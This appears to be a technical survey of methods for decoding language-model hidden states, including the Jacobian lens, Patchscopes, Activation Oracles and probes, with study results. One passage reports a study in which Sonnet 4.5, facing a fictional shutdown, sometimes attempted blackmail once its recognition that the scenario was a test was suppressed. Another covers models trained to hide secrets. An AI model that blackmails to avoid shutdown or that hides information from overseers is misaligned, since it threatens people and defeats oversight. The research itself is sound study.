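If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. At the final layer, J_l is the identity multiplied by a scale factor. Changing one final-layer state doesn't affect the others, so the Jacobian is the identity when t' = t and zero for every later position. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions, and only 128 of them have t' = t, so the average is about 0.016 times the identity. The normalisation then cancels this factor.

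The J-lens differs from a tuned lens in the rotated toy example, in which the later layers turn (−1.0, 0.2) back into (0.2, 1.0) and then add (1.8, 0) after every prefix. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the J-lens undoes the rotation but doesn't add the (1.8, 0). It ranks "dog" first with a probability of 0.64, while the full tuned lens ranks "mat" first, as the model does.

#### Why average over contexts

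A Jacobian computed from one prompt combines a concept's general tendency to make certain words more likely with effects specific to that prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" in the state should raise the score of "8". In most other texts about spiders, it would make the word "spider" more likely later but would not raise the score of "8". Averaging over many unrelated texts keeps the general tendency and mostly cancels the prompt-specific effects.

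Using an average Jacobian has two drawbacks. First, the slopes are exact only for tiny changes to the state, but the lens multiplies the whole state by them. For the state (0.2, 1.0) in the table above, multiplying by the local Jacobian gives (0.6, 1.0), whereas the layer's real output is (0.4, 1.0). Second, the lens uses the same matrix for every kind of text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to loosen this restriction by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobians separately for each cluster.

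Position pairs also contribute very unevenly to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. When they built the lens from only the largest 10% or 20% of pairs, intermediate concepts appeared in the top ten in about 22 cells of the grid per prompt, up from 18.7 with the full average. Using only the largest 1% gave worse results than using all pairs.

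#### Derivatives or regression

The shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues also use one matrix per layer, fitted by linear regression, so it isn't obvious why averaged derivatives should do better. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation. Regression captures what the final state tends to contain when a text involves basketball, including everything that later layers usually compute from basketball. The derivative gives the effect of adding a tiny bit more "basketball" to the state, too little to set off that further processing.

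A theorem in Yan and colleagues complicates this explanation. If hidden states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the regression matrix, and the J-lens would have no advantage. Real states aren't Gaussian, so the two can differ. The theorem also assumes that the final state depends on only one hidden state, but in a transformer it depends on other positions too. The regression matrix includes whatever those positions contribute when they vary together with the hidden state, while the derivative is computed with them held fixed. This difference may matter as much as the small size of the change.

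### Words the model may output now or later

Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens ranks the words that a state makes the model more likely to output at this position or any later one, whereas the logit and tuned lenses estimate the next token. The softmax still produces numbers that add up to one, but they aren't the probabilities of any particular event, so the surprisal of the next word under a J-lens readout is a poor measure of how well a layer predicts that word. The ranking also doesn't show when a word would come, whereas the Future Lens decodes tokens at set distances ahead.

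Nanda illustrates the difference with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about him, including basketball, before anything in the text indicates that sport will come up. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token after "Jordan" but likely to appear a few words later. A lens that counts later positions should therefore make "basketball" easier to detect at "Jordan".

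It is less clear how much the later positions contribute in practice. Gurnee and colleagues tested versions of the lens that use only t' = t. Nanda interprets those tests as showing that such versions were only mildly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain comes from later tokens. In Qwen3-8B, however, Yan and colleagues found that the effect on the current position alone was nearly enough to match the full lens. Concepts appeared in 17.1 cells per prompt when they kept only the pairs with t' = t, and in 15.0 when they removed those pairs.

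### What the readouts contain

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 regardless of the model's depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way up. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they often include words for concepts that appear in neither the text nor the output. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

In one experiment, researchers prompted the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the readouts were first "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers they became "edly", the rest of the word, and the model's output contained nothing about arithmetic.

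The order of such steps can match the order of a calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rose through the rankings together at first. Then 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with a small reproduction, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers examined, the logit lens gives plausible next words such as "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" rank higher. "Spiders" would be an odd next word here, but the concept is needed to complete the sentence.

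These middle-layer concepts also tend to persist across positions. In Sonnet 4.5, the same word stays at the top from one position to the next more often than chance would predict, though this effect fades in the final layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in open models, directions chosen by the J-lens carried over between positions more strongly than random directions did.

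#### The noisy early layers

The noise could mean that early layers hold no such concepts, or that the lens can't decode them. One experiment suggests that the model itself changes near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then measured, without any lens, how close each layer's state was to the state for either country alone. In early layers, the state's closeness to each country followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, the state was close to one country or the other, and it switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

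However, this doesn't rule out a fault in the lens. The J-lens treats the later layers as linear and uses an average in place of the best linear fit, and Yan and colleagues found that both approximations get worse farther from the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the same averaged Jacobian to study uncertainty, avoids the early layers by always reading at two-thirds of the model's depth.

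#### Concepts without a token

The lens can show a concept's full name only if that name is a single token. "Photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" as two words that the reader has to put together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or real content.

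The concepts a lens can identify therefore depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean". Nanda and two students found that this token and three similar ones appeared in the lens's output for puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering the model against these tokens made it miss more puns and rhymes. The researchers call the finding preliminary because strong steering can also simply damage a model.

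### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses using a score based on how high each lens ranks an intermediate concept at its best layer. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets of prompts, and the tuned lens recovered the fewest concepts. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, but much larger for multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhymes and misspellings.

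The score doesn't penalise unrelated words, so a lens could score well and still produce many false leads. Nanda makes a similar point about practical use and would like the rate of false positives to be measured.

The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Its KL divergence from the final output was higher than even the logit lens's through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, in line with their criticism of the tuned lens, but it is a good reason to use a different lens to follow the next-token prediction itself.

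On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted to ten prompts was better than both of the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and fitting it to more prompts improved it only modestly.

### Swapping concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the states to test whether the model uses a concept, since a good readout doesn't show this. A token's direction at layer l is its J-lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W_U J_l. To replace "spider" with "ant", they work out how much of each vector the state contains and swap the two amounts, leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged. If the "spider" vector were (1, 0, 0) and the "ant" vector (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2).

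For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. In another example, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The readout at the start of the second line included "fight", and the line ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose earlier words.

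On 50 two-step questions, the swap put the new answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If that swap worked only because the vector contained part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

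A broader test used one swap on several questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for instance, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded 42 times out of 48, but number-word swaps never succeeded at normal strength. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been weak in the state before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not match the vectors for number tokens.

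#### Is the J-lens part of a state special?

Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for intermediate concepts without the J-lens. They averaged the states from prompts that implied a concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each vector into a part made from 25 J-lens vectors, with positive weights, and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, yet it had most of the effect on 90 two-step questions:

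| What they swapped | Questions where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the concept words | 60% |
| J-lens part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part of the state held fixed | 6% |

Some of this follows from the method, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect the output. But they promote the concept's own word, and here they changed the answer, which is a different word. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-lens directions.

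### Removing concepts

In a wider test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word in the model's own top ten outputs, so that they wouldn't merely delete the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

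When the model read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the model's intermediate states changed the answers to the first two tasks, with Victor Hugo replacing Gabriel García Márquez. It had almost no effect on the other two, and the model went on writing fluent Spanish. A word can therefore be prominent in a readout even when it has little effect on how the model does the task. The lens is built from causal effects, but they are averaged over other texts, so checking whether a word matters in a new case still requires an intervention.

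A test of blackmail is harder to interpret. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Nanda points out that the change may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which would still affect what it did next. He expects some real effect, though, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

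Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache find the parallel close but incomplete.

### Nanda's review and the open-model reproductions

Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared form and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He accepts that the J-lens is better than the logit lens. He is less sure about the more detailed claims, such as the exact properties of the middle layers, and he expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. He mainly recommends using it to generate hypotheses about odd behaviour and then testing them by other means.

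His own replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used Qwen 3.6 27B and 25 prompts. He says the core claims held up, but the detailed results were mixed:

- The multilingual and misspelling tests succeeded. He also counts word association as a success despite low scores, because the test accepted only one right answer and related words ranked much higher than others.
- Two-step questions looked weak but positive at first. On closer inspection, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the hidden-answer objection may apply here. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, which are too closely related.
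- Rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or a less capable model.
- The layers formed four or five overlapping bands, less clearly separated than the regions in Sonnet 4.5.

Reproducing the method took little compute. Fitting a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models. Its developers warn that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models unless the user selects fewer layers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides fitted lenses for several more models, the largest with 122 billion parameters.

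*JLence*, a separate reproduction on a laptop, covers two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports that five of six findings hold, but the first of the six is only that the code works, and another consists of anecdotes. Its clearest result comes from a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In the 42-layer Gemma model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, and the logit lens did so by layer 31. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it tens of thousands of places lower.

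Swaps were less precise than in the Claude models. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency, as intended. The swap didn't change Qwen2.5-7B's answer to a question about Germany, but in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model it made Beijing the most likely capital of Germany too, with a probability of 0.72. In Gemma, the swap had apparently replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France".

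*JLence* couldn't reproduce the contrast between tasks that need these concepts and tasks that don't. Swapping Spanish for French made the models continue the passage in French. In the larger Gemma model, removing J-lens directions lowered multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it almost as much, by 31.8%. That experiment removed a fixed set of 40 directions rather than the strongest ones at each position, so it didn't exactly repeat the original. The failure to reproduce the contrast could come from the method or from using models much smaller than Claude. So far, the evidence for this contrast comes only from Claude.

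### The failed replication on GPT-2

Another independent attempt, on GPT-2, found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens almost everywhere. The main test measured where each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the write-up reports that the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks it lists there are nearly equal, at 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

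The code was probably correct. With J set to the identity, its output matched the logit lens's exactly, and its derivatives agreed with direct measurements to about one part in a million.

Having too few fitting texts probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results. The lens used 30 sequences at first and 150 later, compared with 1,000 in the original, but going from 30 to 150 changed almost nothing, and far fewer were enough for Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen. The choice of positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The unusual states at the start of a text had evidently distorted the average. Even with these positions left out, the J-lens lost the comparison at every layer.

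The J-lens also isn't designed for what the main test measures, which is recovery of the next token. It was the worst of the three lenses at this in Sonnet 4.5 too, so its loss to the logit lens here is consistent with the original paper. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a change of coordinates to correct.

A second test is harder to dismiss because it scored predictions of the tokens one to five places further on, which the J-lens should be better at. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens gave those tokens several thousand times less probability than the logit lens did. The gap was smaller in GPT-2 Medium, but it grew for tokens further ahead. This is evidence against the J-lens as a general predictor of upcoming text in small models. However, the test is severe for a method that ranks words without regard to when they will come, since many of the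 next five tokens in any text are common words such as "the".

Neither test covered intermediate concepts, where the J-lens has its clearest advantage in larger models. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* compared the lenses on these, using the six prompt sets from the original paper. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six, by 0.781 to 0.432 on misspellings, for example. Model size may also matter. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at recovering the next token in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the J-lens was ahead in the 7-billion-parameter one, with 10.7% against 2.7% at layer 19. Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite in Sonnet 4.5, so size alone can't explain which lens predicts the next token better.

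## Decoding later tokens, descriptions and labelled properties

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses turn a hidden state into a ranking of single tokens. A state can also contain information that a ranking of tokens shows poorly, such as a phrase, a person's identity or a grammatical category. Other decoders turn the same vector into a continuation, a description or a label. Many of them use a whole language model, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the state or from the decoder.

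### Future Lens: several tokens from one state

Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the 28-layer open model GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked whether the single state at "in" already contains enough information to predict "York" and "City" as well as "New". They compared four decoders:

- A linear map from the state to a score for every vocabulary token at a later position.
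- A linear map from the state to the final state at a later position, followed by the model's own output step. This works like a tuned lens aimed further ahead.
- A transplant into a fixed prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The saved state replaces the state of the prompt's last token at the same layer, and the model continues from there.
- A transplant into a learned prompt. The prompt consists of ten vectors, trained separately for each layer to bring the output close to the original one by KL divergence. The model's weights stay frozen.

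The main test was how often a decoder's top choice for the token after next matched GPT-J's own. The learned prompt did best, with over 48%. A baseline that used only statistics of neighbouring tokens reached 20.1%. At layer 14, where the learned prompt peaked, the paper splits the results by the length of the prefix's last token. Weighting the two groups by size gives these approximate totals:

| Decoder | What training fits | Accuracy for the token after next |
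|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | the map | 25% |
| Linear map to a later final state | the map | 25% |
| Fixed prompt | nothing | 20% |
| Learned prompt | ten prompt vectors | 49% |

Accuracy also depended on how confident GPT-J was about the next token. The learned prompt predicted the token after next correctly 26% of the time when that confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. Names that span several tokens, which a model might store as a unit, were no easier to predict than other text. Accuracy on these names was 44% for the token after next, then 42% and 37% for the two tokens after that.

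These figures probably overstate what the state alone contains. According to the paper's formulas, the prompt methods receive the tokens in between, so the decoder is given "New" before it predicts "York". GPT-J could often make that prediction without the transplanted state, and the baseline captures only the simplest version of this shortcut. The linear maps don't receive these tokens, so the comparison between the methods is uneven too. Repeating the test with states from unrelated texts would show how much the state adds. The test positions were also favourable, because Pal and colleagues used only those where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

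One result is harder to explain this way. Accuracy was highest at the last layer for the next token, but in the middle of the network for later tokens. The tokens in between help equally at every layer, so the difference must come from the states.

The finished tool shows four decoded tokens in each grid cell. For "Marty McFly from", the cells at "from" first show places such as Havana and Oklahoma, as if the sentence were about his home. "Movie" appears around layer 7 and "Back to the Future" at layer 25. A logit-lens grid could show only "Back" there, which many readers would take for an adverb.

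### Patchscopes: inserting a state into another prompt

Patchscopes, a framework from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, uses a similar transplant but lets the researcher choose the question. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe four steps:

1. Run the model on the source text and save one state.
2. If necessary, apply a map to the state, for example to fit it to a different model.
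3. Run a second prompt, which contains a placeholder token, up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's state with the saved one, and let the model finish the computation and generate text.

If the target is the last layer and there is no map, the procedure reduces to the logit lens. An affine map in step 2 makes it a tuned lens. Most other uses need no training, and their output can be any text the model can write.

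#### "Diana, Princess of Wales", layer by layer

The source text in the paper's main example is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the saved state comes from its last token. The second prompt is a list of names with short descriptions: Syria as a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor, Samsung as a South Korean corporation. It ends with the placeholder "x". The model therefore continues by describing whatever the inserted state represents. In Vicuna 13B, with the state inserted at the layer it came from, the descriptions were as follows:

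| Layer | Description the model generated | What it seems to refer to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | a country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | a title for reigning queens and queens consort | a royal title |
| 5 | a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, her marriage to Prince Charles and her charity work | Diana |

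The state seems to incorporate the words of the name from right to left. It first represents only "Wales", then the title, and by layer 6 the person. The logit lens could not show this, because the next token after "Wales" has little to do with who Diana was.

The layer-6 state may only identify Diana, and the remaining layers could then supply her dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of those later layers. The second prompt never mentions Diana, so her name can't have come from there. It could still be a guess, because Diana is probably the best-known Princess of Wales in the training data. Repeating the procedure with "Catherine, Princess of Wales" would test this.

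They also ran the procedure on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset and compared the output with Wikipedia's descriptions. Similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. When a state is inserted at layer 8, for example, the placeholder has already passed through the earlier layers as an ordinary "x", and the generated words can attend to its states from those layers. The decline therefore doesn't have to mean that the model loses information about the entity.

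In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, an interactive article on the method, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this by always inserting the state at the first layer. In their 40-layer model, the descriptions usually settled on the right entity before layer 20. But inserting a late state at the first layer creates a different problem, because the early layers don't normally receive vectors in that format. The article also warns that the descriptions sometimes contain false information about the entity.

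#### Using the method to predict the next token

Patchscopes can also estimate the model's next token. For this, the second prompt uses a pattern of repeated tokens, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; x", which makes the model more likely to output whatever the state represents. From layer 10 upwards in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched the final prediction more often than the logit lens or a trained affine map. Below layer 10, the trained map was slightly better.

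Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the trained map a tuned lens, but they fitted it by linear regression on the final states rather than by minimizing KL divergence. The map is closer to the shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that Patchscopes outperforms the tuned lens described earlier.

### Activation Oracles: training a model to answer questions about states

Vicuna had no practice at describing inserted states. An Activation Oracle is a language model fine-tuned for that purpose. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that names a layer, then has a question mark for each inserted state, and ends with an ordinary question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, each inserted state v changes the placeholder's state h to

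h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so saved states of length 50 and 500 have equally strong effects if they point in the same direction.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In the largest group, the model had to predict the words just before or after the inserted states. These examples can be made from any text without human labels. The other two kinds were questions about the hidden instructions a chatbot had received and yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, language or truth. For Qwen3-8B, training took ten hours on one H100 processor.

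The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one, a model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that used the model's internal states, which relied on the logit lens. In another, a model follows an encoded instruction and conceals it. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, and a logit-lens method did so in 52%. The oracle's training included no states from these fine-tuned models, so the results are good evidence that it can recover information that is in a state but not in the text. However, Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

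#### Answers that don't come from the state

An oracle can be right for the wrong reason. It may reconstruct the nearby text from the state and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion, or it may answer from its own general knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested Patchscopes and an earlier kind of trained explainer on questions about facts, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text and the question but no states. The trained explainer may still have used the states, but a high score on such questions is not evidence that it did.

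They then trained models on biographies of invented people. When the invented facts matched what people's names suggested, the explainer gave the right country for 72% of people. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer gave any clue, the figure fell to 3%. With wholly invented countries, foods and games, every method scored zero. The states may have contained little of this information, since a linear classifier had only modest success in a related test.

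In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the explainer and gave it states from a model that had never seen those facts. The explainer still gave the invented answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but any knowledge of the facts must have come from the explainer.

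Activation Oracles did somewhat better when Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled facts. The oracles for open models reached about 14%, up from 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

#### Tests on ordinary models

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on Qwen3 models without planted secrets. They judged 49.4% of the answers too vague to be informative. One such answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Other answers were specific but wrong. When the model was working out arrangements of plates, the oracle's output was that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA". The oracle also repeatedly returned "the number 10" when asked which number the model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, whether the answer was 138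 or −8,369.

In their cleverest test, they gave the model a puzzle either in full or with a necessary fact missing, then forced it to write the same words in both cases. The oracle received states from only those words, so it couldn't tell the cases apart by reconstructing the text. It gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact. The states at those words may not have contained the difference, but the oracle also reported missing information in 59% of the complete puzzles.

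The oracle had some successes. It detected when the researchers had steered the model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, before any change was visible in the text. It also chose the right reason for a change of approach 66% of the time from four options, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text, although this test had just 15 questions.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results came from the scoring. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which hides useful information in the difference between their scores for "yes" and "no". On one test for flattery of the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50%, but ranking the cases by that difference gave a ranking score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The scoring can't easily explain all the poor results, since Jakkli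 and colleagues also reported a ranking score, which was only 0.55 to 0.60 on their own flattery test.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training data and the insertion method, but their oracles' answers still often contain made-up content. A simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. This filter only removes errors that vary between attempts, so it would probably not have caught "the number 10". The conference version of the earlier study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends also running the oracle with no states, to show what it would have answered without them.

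#### Checking a description by rebuilding the state

Nobody knows the correct description of most hidden states, so examples with known answers are hard to collect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, address this by training two models together. One describes the state in words, and the other rebuilds the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small squared error between the original and rebuilt states. The rebuilt states captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

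A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which the first model started by learning deliberately false descriptions. After full training, the pair still captured 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal pair, but fewer than 1% of its claims about the text were true. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild most of the state. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about a text's theme 64% of the time, but about its details only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more likely to be true.

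### Linear probes: classifiers for a chosen property

A linear probe answers a much narrower question. The researcher chooses a property, such as part of speech, collects states with known labels, and trains a classifier:

p = softmax(A h + b)

The formula resembles the logit lens without normalisation, but A has one row per label, whereas W_U has one per token. Training sets the values of A while the model stays frozen. A probe can only output one of its labels, so it can't generate a made-up description, but it always outputs a label, even when none applies to the state.

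A probe can also be highly accurate when the state doesn't represent the property being labelled. In "The cat sat on the mat", a probe could label "cat" as a noun because the state represents its grammatical role, or because the probe recognises the word and has memorised that it is a noun. In the second case, the state needs to contain only the word's identity.

#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used in part-of-speech tagging. "Cat" might get label 7 and "sat" label 31, and each word keeps its label wherever it appears. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tagging task minus its accuracy on the random one.

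They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was not meaningfully better at the real task, but it could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the states. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels.

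Selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent grammar best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Success on a control task depends partly on the state, though it is usually attributed entirely to the probe. The probe has to identify each word from the state before it can assign the word's random label, so low selectivity can reflect a state in which word identity is very clear. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned the random labels with 74.48% accuracy, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself.

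The random labels should also control for the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, so they must detect something besides position.

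#### Probes compared with Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact in GPT-J. Patchscopes was clearly better on six and worse on one. It correctly identified a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe.

The comparison favoured Patchscopes in two ways. Patchscopes was counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for any of the possible target layers, while the probe was scored on a single prediction. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a classifier with many possible answers. A probe trained on only a few chief executives can't output the names of others, whatever the state contains. The result shows an advantage of an open vocabulary, but it doesn't show that probes are poor at detecting a property with a few well-represented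 labels.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Training needed | Output vocabulary | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | What would the output step give for this state? | None | Single tokens | Early states may not fit the output step |
| Tuned lens | Which next token does this state usually lead to? | An affine map per layer, on ordinary text | Single tokens | The map can do work that the model has not yet done |
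| Jacobian lens | Which words does this state make more likely, now or later? | None, but needs derivatives averaged over many texts | Single tokens | An average effect may not hold in a particular text |
| Future Lens | Which tokens will follow, several steps ahead? | A learned prompt per layer for the best version | Short token sequences | The model can complete familiar phrases without the state |
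| Patchscopes | How does the model describe this state in a new prompt? | Usually none | Free text | Later layers add facts, and the placeholder interferes |
| Activation Oracle | What is the answer to this question about the state? | Fine-tuning on about a million examples | Free text | Invented content, or answers from nearby text and general knowledge |
| Linear probe | Does this state predict a chosen property? | Labelled examples for each property | The chosen labels | The probe may memorise words or use a correlated property |

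## At what depth predictions form

Most studies of how a prediction develops across layers use the logit lens, so their results for early layers share its weaknesses. Some also remove layers or replace hidden states and then observe the model's real output. Those results don't depend on a decoder, so they deserve more weight.

### The four-stage account

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that transformers process text in four stages. They studied GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on a million tokens of varied text.

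| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
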